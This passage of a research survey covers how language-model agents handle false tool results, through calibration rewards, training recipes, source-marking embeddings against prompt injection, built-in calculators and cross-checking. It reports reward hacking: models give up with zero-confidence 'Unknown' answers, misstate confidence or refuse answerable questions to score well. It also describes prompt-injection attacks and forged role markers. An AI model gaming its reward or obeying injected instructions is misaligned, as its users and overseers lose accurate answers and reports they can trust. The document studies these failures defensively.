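A correct answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one never earns more than 0. The slope of the expected reward is now 2[β1p(1 − q) − β2(1 − p)q]. Setting it to zero gives

q = pβ1 / (pβ1 + (1 − p)β2)

This equals p for every p only if β1 = β2. Otherwise the reward trains the model to misstate its confidence. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the best confidence to state is 60% when the two weights are equal, 43% when β2 is twice β1, and 75% when β1 is twice β2. The distortion doesn't change the order of the answers, so it raises calibration error without affecting AUROC. A developer who knows the weights can reverse the distortion, but Xuan and colleagues don't report which weights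 they used.

### When a reward invites wrong answers

A confidence reward can also favor deliberately wrong answers over honest attempts. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, is perfectly calibrated and earns 0 under both rewards. Under the Brier form, an honest attempt with probability p of success and stated confidence p earns p − λp(1 − p) on average. With λ = 2 and a 30% chance of success, the average is −0.12, so a deliberately wrong answer earns more. With λ = 1 the average is p², which is never negative but can be very small, such as 0.01 for a 10% chance of success.

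In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved which rewards avoid this problem. The Brier form is safe only if λ is at most 1, and the margin-separated form is safe and honest when β1 = β2. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source passages removed. On the hardest questions, it got 21.0% right when trained for correctness alone, 20.3% with λ = 1 and 9.6% with λ = 2. Some models learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

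Xuan and colleagues compared two closely related forms of reward. If β1 and β2 both equal β, the margin-separated reward is (1 + β) times the Brier reward with λ = β/(1 + β). For β = 0.5, it is 1.5 times the Brier reward with λ = 1/3. The constant factor hardly matters because they trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several attempts at each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With equal weights, the margin-separated reward therefore amounts to the Brier reward with λ below 1.

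### Results of the confidence training

Xuan and colleagues trained three models to answer questions using a tool that searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table shows their results on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions that they did not use in training.

| Model | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Correctness | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| | Brier, λ = 1 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
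| | Brier, λ = 1/3 | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.740 |
| | Margin-separated | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness | 40.7% | 0.441 | 0.776 |
| | Brier, λ = 1 | 24.4% | 0.050 | 0.940 |
| | Brier, λ = 1/3 | 40.5% | 0.177 | 0.798 |
| | Margin-separated | 40.9% | 0.150 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3-4B | Correctness | 42.2% | 0.287 | 0.874 |
| | Brier, λ = 1 | 33.1% | 0.036 | 0.973 |
| | Brier, λ = 1/3 | 40.1% | 0.127 | 0.912 |
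| | Margin-separated | 41.8% | 0.106 | 0.929 |

The margin-separated reward cut ECE by 23% to 68% across all three models and three sets of questions. The largest cut was for the smallest model, whose accuracy did not fall. The largest relative gain in AUROC was about 17%, from 0.600 to 0.699 for Qwen2.5-3B on NQ.

The scores for λ = 1 look best but are misleading. Accuracy fell by 9 to 16 points, and Xuan and colleagues suspect that the models exploited the reward. A model that often gives up and reports 0% confidence scores very well on both calibration and discrimination. Accuracy doesn't have to fall, however. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a reward algebraically equivalent to RLCR's, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049.

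AUROC is the more important measure here, because a developer can reduce ECE without training the model. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) collected a model's stated confidence on questions with known answers and fitted a curve that converts it into the actual success rate. This cut ECE from 0.618 to 0.029 on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects. Such a curve can't improve how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so a gain in AUROC is better evidence that the model learned something. AUROC improved modestly in Xuan and colleagues' tests.

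Their figures also suggest that the smaller models learned to label answers as right or wrong rather than to give graded confidence. For the 3B and 4B models trained with the margin-separated reward, ECE and the Brier score differed by at most 0.003 on every set of questions. The two measures are equal when a model gives only 0% or 100% confidence, and would rarely match so closely otherwise. The models would have earned a higher reward by giving 60% when they had a 60% chance of being right. Wang and colleagues suggest that they may not have learned to do this because training can reinforce only the confidence values that a model happens to produce during its attempts.

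Xuan and colleagues also switched the trained agents to live web search. They report that these agents were better calibrated than agents trained only for correctness, and similarly accurate (71.0% against 70.3% for the 7B model). But live search was a much better tool for these questions than the old copy of Wikipedia, raising the 3B model's accuracy from 36.6% to 76.2%. The test shows that the training carried over to a different search engine, but not that it would hold up with a worse one.

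With the Python interpreter, the improvement was smaller on hard problems. On AIME 2024, ECE fell from 0.692 to 0.573 and AUROC rose from 0.489 to 0.548, barely better than chance.

All of these models had 3 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models. The rewards also require questions with known answers, so the method doesn't apply directly to a long report or an open-ended plan. The search results contained only ordinary noise, such as irrelevant pages. Xuan and colleagues didn't plant any false results, so the trained agents might still be confident in a false claim if every page repeats it.

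### When a tool becomes less reliable

Calibration training teaches a model to state confidence that matches how reliable the tool was during training. If the tool later becomes less reliable and nothing in the context shows this, the model has no basis for lowering its stated confidence.

A model that learned calibrated confidence when its tool was right 95% of the time will be overconfident in every result if the tool's accuracy falls to 70%, even if true and false results each look the same as before. It will still give 95% confidence to a result with no suspicious features, which now has a 70% chance of being right. A feature that is 19 times as common among false results as among true ones turns the original 95-to-5 odds into even odds, so the model learned to give results with that feature 50% confidence. They now have about an 11% chance of being right. AUROC stays the same because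 the order of the results hasn't changed.

Xuan and colleagues didn't test this case, but two other studies looked at how agents react when their tools change. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents several groups of tools that did the same job and changed, without warning, which group worked. The agents could see whether each call had succeeded. After a change to a group that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of its turns, compared with 98% when nothing changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 39%, compared with 80%. Ye measured which tools the agents chose, not how confident they were. Still, some agents kept to a failing routine even with explicit feedback, which a silent error doesn't provide.

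Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, found something similar in agents that keep notes or histories of earlier work. After a silent change to a tool, experienced agents failed on most tasks, while agents new to the task mostly succeeded. The experienced agents copied their old calls even when the tool's description showed the change, and telling them about the update barely helped. The study tested memory rather than trained weights, but it shows that agents can do worse with outdated information about a tool than with no information about it.

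When an agent's confidence is outdated, a developer can check a fresh sample of its answers and refit the curve that converts stated confidence into a success rate, as in *Calibrate-Then-Act*. This takes less work than retraining. But it is hard to know when to refit, because a tool can become less reliable without returning an error. The developer would therefore need to run regular spot checks, even while everything appears to work.

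### Training agents to reject false search results

A confidence figure warns the user, but the agent may still give the wrong answer. In the Seoul study, Yang and colleagues tried to train agents not to adopt false search results in the first place. They trained Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B with four widely used recipes:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model to imitate 194 successful runs with correct results.
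- A second version of SFT added 64 runs in which Qwen3-30B had resisted a false result.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) used 327 pairs of responses to the same false result, and trained the model to prefer the one that resisted it.
- GRPO used 452 questions, each with correct results and with altered ones, and rewarded correct answers in both cases.

The researchers then tested each model on the 418 FreshQA questions from their main study, none of which they had used for training. The table shows each model's accuracy when given correct results and its adoption rate for plausible false ones.

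| Model | Measure | Before | SFT | SFT with resistance | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Accuracy | 92.8% | 91.6% | 90.7% | 91.1% | 92.1% |
| | Adoption | 83.1% | 81.9% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Accuracy | 94.5% | 83.5% | 85.6% | 93.8% | 94.7% |
| | Adoption | 68.8% | 80.9% | 78.6% | 67.4% | 71.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Accuracy | 95.5% | 88.3% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
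| | Adoption | 67.2% | 61.2% | 71.6% | 66.1% | 68.1% |

DPO was the only recipe that lowered adoption in every model. Its largest reduction was 4.7 points, for Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct results fell by 1.7 points. The reductions for the other two models were small enough to be due to chance. GRPO preserved accuracy but raised adoption in two of the three models. Those increases could also be due to chance, as could its reduction for Qwen3-30B, so the safest reading is that GRPO had little effect.

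SFT did the most harm. It lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy by 11 points and made the model adopt false results 12 points more often. One likely reason is that Qwen3-30B wrote all the training examples, so the other two models were learning to imitate how another model works. Plain SFT made Gemma adopt false results 6.1 points less often, but it also lowered Gemma's accuracy by 7.2 points.

The researchers also tried on-policy distillation on Gemma-4-12B, in which the model being trained writes its own answers and a teacher model scores each token. All three versions, with false results in 10%, 25% and 80% of the training contexts, did worse than the original model. Accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and adoption of false results rose from 79.1% to between 80.6% and 82.2%.

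These training runs were small. Frontier developers use far more data, and Yang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the scales they tested. Still, simple prompts did about as well. Telling six models to check conflicting results with another search lowered average adoption from 75.4% to 70.0% and left accuracy at 94.2%.

### Why a reward for correct answers may teach adoption

Yang and colleagues don't explain why GRPO failed. The make-up of its training data suggests a reason, but this is an inference they didn't test.

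Half of the 904 training prompts had correct results. The other half had altered results, split equally among plausible false answers, answers to other questions, invented answers, and mixtures of one false search result and four correct ones. The model can often recognise the answers to other questions and the invented ones. If it can't tell a plausible false answer from a true one, it can't distinguish the 452 prompts whose results all support the truth from the 113 whose results all support a plausible falsehood. Following the results earns the reward in 80% of these cases.

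A model that ignores the search results earns the reward only when it already knows the answer. Without a tool, the three models answered between 38% and 55% of the FreshQA questions correctly. If they knew about as much of the training material, following the search results was a much better policy than ignoring them. The mixed prompts also reward giving the answer found in most of the results. Under these conditions, a reward for correct answers teaches the model to adopt plausible results, including false ones.

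With GRPO, the model also learns nothing from a prompt when every attempt earns the same reward. The researchers sampled four attempts per prompt. If the model adopts a plausible false answer in 83% of attempts, as Qwen3-30B did before training, all four attempts do so in at least 47% of cases, and all get 0. All four also get 0 when the model doesn't know the answer, because none can be right.

The reward also gave no credit for expressing doubt, so an agent that repeated the false answer earned 0 whether it sounded confident or included a clear warning. DPO avoided part of this problem by rewarding resistance directly, which may be why it did slightly better. But a model that can't recognise false results can do what DPO rewards only by resisting results in general, and it would then reject true ones too.

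### Training agents to keep searching

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) got much larger gains on a related problem. They added up to eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to a collection of Wikipedia passages, but left the passage with the true answer in place. With eight copies, Qwen2.5-7B switched to the false answer on 61% of the questions it had got right before.

They also found evidence that rewarding only correct answers does harm. After ordinary reinforcement learning on unaltered passages, the same model switched on 63% to 69% of the questions. It also became less likely to admit ignorance. When the researchers deleted the passage with the answer, the untrained model declined to answer 47% of the time, compared with 3% to 14% for the trained versions. As with failed tools, a reward that gives no credit for admitting ignorance encourages guessing.

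Their own reward is 1 for a correct answer backed by the original source, or for declining when the source is gone. It is 0 for declining a question that has an answer and −λ for a wrong answer. When the agent has found the source, it should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), the same rule that Subramani and colleagues use for tool calls.

Standard GRPO would cancel this penalty. Suppose one of four attempts declines an answerable question and the other three are wrong. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the attempt that declined scores 1.73 and the wrong ones score −0.58, whether λ is 0.1 or 10. With λ = 0.1, the model soon refused 61% to 79% of the questions it could have answered. The researchers therefore left out the division. Before reinforcement learning, they also trained the model on example runs that searched past the repeated claim to the original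 source.

The trained agents switched to the false answer on only 29% to 31% of the questions, 30 to 44 points below seven published search agents. This doesn't contradict the Seoul result, because an agent in *EchoSpec* could still find the truth if it kept looking. In the Seoul tests, the researchers rewrote the search results to support the false answer, so an agent that searched again would usually find the same falsehood. Yang, Zeng and Li also found that their untrained agents judged the evidence fairly well once they had retrieved the original passage, and failed mostly because they stopped searching too soon. The training improved an external check, further searching, and it worked because the original passage was available to find. Even so, the trained agents reached that passage in only 26% to 27% of the runs with eight false copies.

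### The case for further training

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that developers should train models to report their uncertainty faithfully, so that their words match their internal state. If a model would give the same answer in only six of ten attempts, it should sound unsure, whether or not the answer is true. They call the wider ability to be aware of one's uncertainty and act on it metacognition.

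They prefer this goal to eliminating errors because models are poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Published AUROC scores for factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. If it could express doubt instead, the user would keep those answers and know which ones to check. Matching a model's words to its internal state should also be easier than matching them to the world, because the training needs no information that the model lacks.

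For agents, Yona and colleagues describe this awareness as a control layer. An agent that knows when it is unsure can decide when to search and can weigh what it finds against what it already believed. They want tests to penalise an agent for trusting a source that contradicts something it knows, even if its final answer is right. However, an agent trained with this penalty could also learn to reject true reports that a fact has changed.

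Guo and colleagues found signs in their model's activations that it had a confidence signal before training and that training improved how it expressed that signal. The share of its wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. They also taught a model to write a marker when it became unsure while reasoning. With a probe used to select which markers should trigger a search, the system caught 88.2% of the wrong answers, up from 15.1% before training. An agent could similarly learn to mark doubtful tool results.

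False tool results are a harder case because they can change the internal state the model is supposed to report. Zhou and colleagues found that misleading passages often left models more certain of their wrong answers. A model that faithfully reported its confidence would then express high confidence in a falsehood, which Yona and colleagues call an honest mistake. To be useful, the agent would have to keep track of its confidence from before the result arrived and report the conflict. None of the training recipes in the Seoul study rewarded agents for doing this.

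Tan and colleagues describe a family of rewards under which a model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. Some of these punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, which a developer might want where acting on a false result is dangerous. However, they can lower accuracy. On the easiest problems in one mathematics set, the most cautious reward gave an accuracy of 33.1%, compared with 53.1% for a reward based on correctness alone. A better reward also gives the model no new information about whether a tool result is true.

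The Seoul study's reasoning records give a rough idea of how much such training could achieve. When Qwen3-30B-Think adopted a wrong number from the code tool, it had usually written the correct one in its reasoning. Training it to act on its own calculation, or at least to mention the conflict, could therefore help in most of those runs. When it adopted a false search result, its reasoning seldom contained the correct answer. Training might produce more warnings in those runs, but the agent would usually still need another source to find the right answer.

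## Changes to the network: marking sources and computing inside the model

A model trained to doubt its tools still receives their results as ordinary tokens, and it still has to check a sum by working through it as text. Two proposals change the network itself. One marks every token with its source, and the other builds exact calculation into the model.

### Marking every token with its source

A network first converts each token into an embedding, a list of a few thousand numbers that it looks up in a table. The word "sunny" has the same embedding whether the user typed it or a weather tool returned it, so the model has to infer the source from nearby markers such as the message header. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that these markers take up only a few tokens, so their influence may fade over a long document, and that an attacker who knows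 them can copy them into a web page.

Their method adds a second table with one row for each of four sources: system instructions, user messages, outside data and the model's own output. The software around the model already knows which is which, so it gives each token a source number. The network then adds the two rows:

input = token embedding + source embedding

Fine-tuning trains the new table along with the model's other weights. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, a table for four sources adds only 16,384 parameters. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers could split outside data into tool results and web pages, so that tool results have their own mark.

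*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed rotation instead of a learned table. It leaves the embeddings of instructions unchanged and rotates those of data by 90 degrees. The network splits each data embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair (a, b) into (−b, a), so (0.3, 0.8, −0.5, 0.1) becomes (−0.8, 0.3, −0.1, −0.5). The rotation adds no parameters and preserves the distances between data tokens, so words with similar meanings stay close together. An existing model has to be trained to use the rotated embeddings, so the researchers fine-tuned each model on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions, inputs and answers.

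### Results against hidden instructions

Both groups wanted to stop prompt injection, an attack in which a web page or email contains instructions that the model then follows. Zverev and colleagues first inserted an unrelated command into either the instructions or the data, and gave models credit for following it only when it appeared in the instructions. Models with ASIDE scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher on this test than the same models fine-tuned with ordinary markers.

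ASIDE also made attacks less successful, although its training examples contained no attacks. The table shows attack success rates averaged over six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

| Attack test | Ordinary markers | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, standard attacks | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, new attacks | 45% | 36% |

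The averages combine very different results from individual models. On the new StruQ attacks, nearly all of the improvement came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. The other four models averaged about 50% with ordinary markers and 49% with ASIDE.

Wu and colleagues reported that learned source embeddings improved average resistance to attacks by up to 15.75% on one benchmark and 18.68% on another. Zverev and colleagues tested the same method and found much less benefit. It lowered attack success by about 2 points on BIPIA's text tasks but raised it by about 6 on the new StruQ attacks. The two groups used different training data, and some of Wu and colleagues' data included attacks, which may explain part of the disagreement.

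ASIDE may do better because its mark lasts longer inside the network. With both methods, a probe could tell instructions from data perfectly at the first layer. In later layers, the probe's accuracy fell to about the level of ordinary markers with learned source embeddings but stayed higher with ASIDE. When the researchers replaced a hidden instruction's rotated embeddings with ordinary ones, the model obeyed the instruction almost twice as often.

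### What a mark adds to judging truth

A source mark makes it harder for text from one source to pass for text from another. The runtime assigns the mark, so nothing in a web page can give it the mark of a user message. But the model still depends on the runtime, which could put a tool's mark on a result that no tool returned. Detecting that would require a signed record of the call.

A mark also can't help a model distinguish a true result from a false one when both come from the same tool, because both get the same mark. It can help when the model uses tools that differ in reliability. Suppose half the results come from a tool that is right 95% of the time and half from one that is right 60% of the time. A model that scores each result by its tool's overall reliability has an AUROC of 0.75 across all the results, even though it is at chance within each tool. An ordinary model could do the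 same by reading the tool's name in the message header, so the mark's only advantage is that it makes the source harder to forge or lose track of.

Long tasks pose another problem because a model may copy a false price from a tool result into its own notes. Wu and colleagues' scheme marks the copy as the model's output, so the tool's mark would be missing when later steps rely on the notes. Both groups tested only single exchanges, so their results don't show how often this would happen in an agent's work.

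### The same content through different channels

A clearer mark could make a model trust tool results more or less. The Seoul study offers some evidence on this. Yang and colleagues presented their altered content to six models in three ways: as a tool result, as information from the user, and as text under the heading "Context". The table gives the average adoption rates.

| Content | Tool result | From the user | Under "Context" |
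|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

With code output, the models almost never adopted a false number unless it came from the tool. They solved about 97% of the problems when the user supplied the correct number, compared with about 86% when they had no number to go on. They therefore seem to have used the user's numbers when they were right and rejected them when they were wrong, as a good internal check should.

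The channel may not be the only cause, since the conditions also differed in tool access. In the tool condition, the model had instructions to use the tool and could rerun its program, while in the other two it had no tool. If the researchers used their standard prompt for tasks without tools, as they did for search, that prompt also told the model to solve the problem itself. A cleaner test would keep the prompt and tools the same and change only the label on the number.

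With search results, the effect of the channel varied between models. Gemma-4-31B adopted 66.0% of the false answers when they came from its own searches and 83.7% when the user supplied them. For GPT-OSS-20B, the rates were 81.4% and 74.5%. The comparison is again imperfect, because the agents wrote their own queries, while the user's version always contained the same five results.

These results suggest that a source mark could backfire. Models can already tell tool results from user messages, and in the code task they accepted a false number far more often when it came from the tool than when it came from the user. If a model has learned that code output is nearly always right, a clearer mark could strengthen that habit. ASIDE's fine-tuning wouldn't correct this, because its examples taught the model to use the marked text rather than question it. Developers would have to include false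 results under the tool's mark in the training examples, and the model would still need some way to recognise them.

### Reliability labels

A label can give the model more information than a source mark by indicating how reliable a result is. Yang and colleagues added labels to their false search results and told the same six models to consider the labels when choosing an answer.

| Label | Average adoption rate |
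|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Reliability: Low | 70.3% |
| Reliability: High | 74.9% |
| Reliability: 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Reliability: 0.50 | 71.8% |
| Reliability: 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Source: Wikipedia | 72.4% |
| Source: Reuters | 72.2% |
| Source: Reddit | 72.0% |
| Source: X | 71.1% |

All six models adopted false answers less often when they were labelled Low than when they were labelled High. On questions where the model received the false answer under both labels, the average difference was small, at 4.4 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 5.9). A model that took a reliability of 0.10 literally should nearly always prefer an answer it knew, but the models adopted 71.5% of the false answers with that label. Without the instruction to consider the labels, no label had a statistically significant effect.

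The design may understate how well labels can work. Every result in a search had the same label, so a model that distrusted one result couldn't choose a better-rated one. Labels might work better when some results are marked High and others Low. But the researchers labelled only false results, so the test can't show whether a Low label would also make models reject true ones.

Another problem is who would assign the labels. A website has an obvious reason to call itself reliable. Yang and colleagues suggest that search providers could add labels based on evidence about their results, but providers also want their products to look good, and a provider that could identify a false result could remove it instead of labeling it. The agent's developer has a better incentive to be honest, and could check a sample of each tool's results and label the tool with its measured accuracy. That label would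 help the model compare tools but, like a source mark, it couldn't show which of a tool's results are wrong.

Source marks could at least protect reliability labels from forgery. If the runtime wrote the labels under its own mark, a web page that included the words "reliability: high" would still be marked as outside data. The model would have to learn to rely only on labels with the runtime's mark.

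### A calculator inside the model

Building a calculator into the model would let it compare the tool's result with its own. It could also shorten the model's reasoning, since *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models used 5,000 to 30,000 reasoning tokens on a single calculation.

An early attempt, cited in *AI-rithmetic* (2026), was OccamLLM, which Owen Dugan and colleagues presented in 2024 as a way to do exact arithmetic in one step. Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, describe another design, the Integrated Gated Calculator. They inserted it after an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. If a user asks for 4817 × 263, it works as follows:

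1. The module waits until the user's message ends, when the whole problem is available.
2. Its input part uses attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out relevant earlier tokens, to find the numbers and the operation. It estimates each digit separately and puts the digits in fixed slots, starting from the left: 4, 8, 1, 7, then blanks.
3. The calculator takes the most probable digit in each slot, multiplies the two numbers with ordinary computer arithmetic, and converts the product, 1266871, back into digits.
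4. The output part uses these digits to change the activations of the tokens that follow. A learned gate controls the size of each change and can stay near zero when the text needs no arithmetic.

The slots start from the left because Llama splits numbers from the left, so 4817 becomes "481" and "7". When Dietz and Klakow aligned the digits on the right, training often failed.

Ordinary training can't pass through the calculator, because choosing the most probable digit is an all-or-nothing step. The researchers therefore trained the input part on problems with the numbers and operation labelled, and the output part on the correct results. Training took 10,000 examples and two to four days on one graphics processor. They trained the module's 17 million parameters and left the original model unchanged.

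The table shows accuracy on BigBench Arithmetic, a benchmark with numbers of up to five digits. The comparison model had the same number of added parameters and the same training data, but no calculator.

| Operation | Fine-tuned without calculator | With calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 99% |
| Subtraction | 88% | 99% |
| Multiplication | 22% | 99% |
| Division | 75% | 98% |

The calculator made the biggest difference in multiplication. Since its arithmetic is exact, the remaining errors must come from reading the problem or writing the answer. The test problems used simple sentences with one calculation each, so they were easy to read. Dietz and Klakow didn't test word problems. The module also can't handle numbers longer than the limit set before training.

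### Exact circuits and programs

Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, built arithmetic into IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B without training, by adding weights calculated from formulas. Each model also got extra activations, separate from those it uses for language, to carry digits from layer to layer. On 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits, Granite's share of correct answers rose from 15.7% to 97.1% and Qwen's from 47.3% to 99.5%. Scores on general reasoning tests hardly changed.

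The circuit handles addition, subtraction and multiplication of whole numbers. For multiplication, the two numbers can have at most seven digits in total, as in 4817 × 263. The circuit is designed to do nothing on any other input, and it stayed inactive in all 11,134 test cases where it should have, including decimals, numbers with commas, chains of operations and sums that began with a dollar sign.

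This caution prevents many errors, but it means the circuit couldn't have checked the code tool's results in the Seoul study, where nearly all the problems contained decimals and a third were logarithms or powers. A more useful circuit would have to cover the calculations that people give models a code tool to do.

Other researchers have put whole programs inside transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Loom* (2026) describes Tzamos's interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level format that many programming languages can be compiled to. The interpreter runs inside a seven-layer transformer, which receives the program as tokens and writes out each step of the execution. But Sah notes that this is a specialised machine rather than a general language model. A language model that sent it a program would still be using a tool, and would have to decide whether to trust the result.

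*LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) goes further by embedding a small trained network in the weights of a larger model, so that the larger model reproduces the small network's calculations exactly. This includes any mistakes the small network makes, so exact calculation doesn't guarantee true answers.

### Which tool results these methods could check

A built-in calculator could check a product, a column total or the number of days between two dates. A built-in interpreter could check the output of any deterministic program if the model had the code and all its inputs, including any data the program read from a live database. It could catch numbers that someone altered after the program ran, as in the Seoul study, but not a mistake in the program itself.

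Even for arithmetic, the model shouldn't always prefer its own result. If the built-in calculator is right 99% of the time, the code tool is right 99.9% of the time, and their errors are independent, the tool is right in about 91% of their disagreements. But the agent could recheck only the cases where they disagree and accept the rest. In 100,000 calculations, there would be about 1,100 disagreements, which would include 99 of the tool's 100 errors.

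The model would also have to act on the warning. In the Seoul code task, Qwen3-30B-Think had already written the correct number in most of the runs where it adopted a false one, so a calculator would have added little there. Dietz and Klakow's gates change the activations directly, so their calculator could influence the answer more than a number in the model's notes does. But Dietz and Klakow tested arithmetic on its own, without a tool result that contradicted the calculator.

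None of these methods can check a fact about the world by calculation. A model can add up the items on an invoice, but it can't calculate whether the customer bought them, who the German chancellor is, or what the temperature is in San Francisco. Dietz and Klakow suggest replacing the calculator with a lookup table, so that a model could consult a database in the same single step. The stored facts could come from a better source than the model's training data, but someone would have to keep them correct and up to date.

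## Calling the tool again or asking a second source

An agent that can't judge a tool result from the information it already has can look for more evidence by repeating the call, trying a different tool or asking another model. The new evidence helps only if it is likely to be right when the original result is wrong.

### How much a second source adds

Suppose two sources are each right 90% of the time. If they make errors independently, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of cases. If they share a cause of error, such as a faulty press release that both copied, the figure can approach 10%. For an error rate e and a correlation ρ between the errors,

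P(both wrong) = e² + ρ × e(1 − e)

The table assumes the worst case, in which two wrong sources always give the same wrong answer.

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Sources disagree | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 18% | 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 94.0% |
| 1 (copies) | 10% | 0% | 90% |

If a source is right 90% of the time, checking its answer against a copy leaves the probability that the answer is true at 90%, because the copy repeats any errors. An agent that finds the same article on two websites therefore learns almost nothing from the second about whether the article is true. Disagreement is more informative, but it doesn't show which source is wrong when both are equally reliable. A majority vote of three independent sources, each right 90% of the time, would be right 97.2% of the time.

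Independent errors are even less of a problem when there are many possible wrong answers. Two people who each get a long multiplication wrong will rarely arrive at the same wrong number. Language models, however, often make the same mistakes. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have scored over 99% even with each model right only 80% of the time.

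Using models from different companies doesn't solve this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Surprising outcomes may explain part of this, since they make every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found correlated errors on questions with fixed answers, and the correlation was stronger between more accurate models. Two excellent models may therefore be less independent than developers expect.

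### Retrying when the data are still correct

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tests how much it helps to check a tool's result again. In its benchmark, ToxicBench, agents answer questions about small tables of sales, stock or clinic data. Software between the agent and its tools alters a result but leaves the table unchanged. For example, Store B has the highest revenue, at $450,000, but the altered result attributes that revenue to Store A.

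Some altered results contain a changed number or ranking. Others attach the right number to the wrong label, swap the meanings of two columns, or include passages that support a wrong conclusion. On 118 tasks, altered results lowered a GPT model's success rate from 99% to 67% in one agent framework, from 98% to 59% in another and from 92% to 66% in a third. The false result reached the agent in only 74% to 86% of the runs, so the success rate fell further in the runs where the agent saw it.

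Tao and Yin then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a second attempt. In these runs, the software altered only one result.

| Method | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 16.9 s |
| Two separate attempts, using the second answer | 100% | 35.9 s |
| Second attempt checks the first answer | 90% | 33.6 s |
| Second attempt checks the first answer, with a checklist | 97% | 39.8 s |

Tao and Yin's proposed remedy was a checklist that told the agent to consider units, denominators, column meanings and whether each value belonged to the right item, and to call the tool again. It did no better than simply starting again. Starting again worked because the software had already made its one alteration, so later calls returned correct data.

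The 90% figure for checking without a checklist may be too low. When people graded a separate sample of 20 tasks, they marked all of that method's answers correct, while the automatic scorer had marked 80% correct.

A retry loses its advantage when the fault persists. In another 1,572 runs, the software altered each eligible result with a probability between 25% and 100%. The agents received at least one false result in 1,054 of these runs. In 101 of those 1,054, the agent made a relevant check and still gave the false answer. In 78 of the 101, every relevant check had also returned altered data, so the agent had not ignored good evidence.

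Tao and Yin isolated this effect in a smaller experiment. On 24 questions about penguins, cars and bicycle rentals, the agent first received a false result and gave a false answer. They then had it review that answer or retry the question from the start, using a new result that was either correct or false. The agent succeeded in 47 of 48 reviews and all 48 retries when the new result was correct, but failed in all 96 attempts when it was false.

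The agents could have found the correct answers with other queries, because the software altered only one query in each task. An agent that received a false average could have asked for the sum and the count and divided the sum by the count. None of the agents that received a second false result tried this. Agents made other queries in 10 of the 48 reviews where they received a correct result and so had two conflicting numbers. Agreement between two false results may have discouraged the agents from looking further.

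Tao and Yin distinguish doing a new calculation from consulting a new source. Every ToxicBench task allows a new calculation, but none offers a second source, so no check would catch an error in the original table. Tao and Yin suggest that future agents should look for independent evidence within a fixed budget.

### Instructions to compare, verify or disclose

Agents may need instructions to look for such evidence. Yang and colleagues tested three on six models:

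- **Compare:** check the result against what you know and the limits of the task before answering.
- **Verify:** if the result conflicts with what you know, make one different query or calculation to look for independent evidence against it.
- **Disclose:** if the evidence conflicts, tell the user the competing claims and the reasons for each.

The table gives average accuracy with correct results and the adoption rate for plausible false answers, replaced claims and the smaller code errors.

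| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
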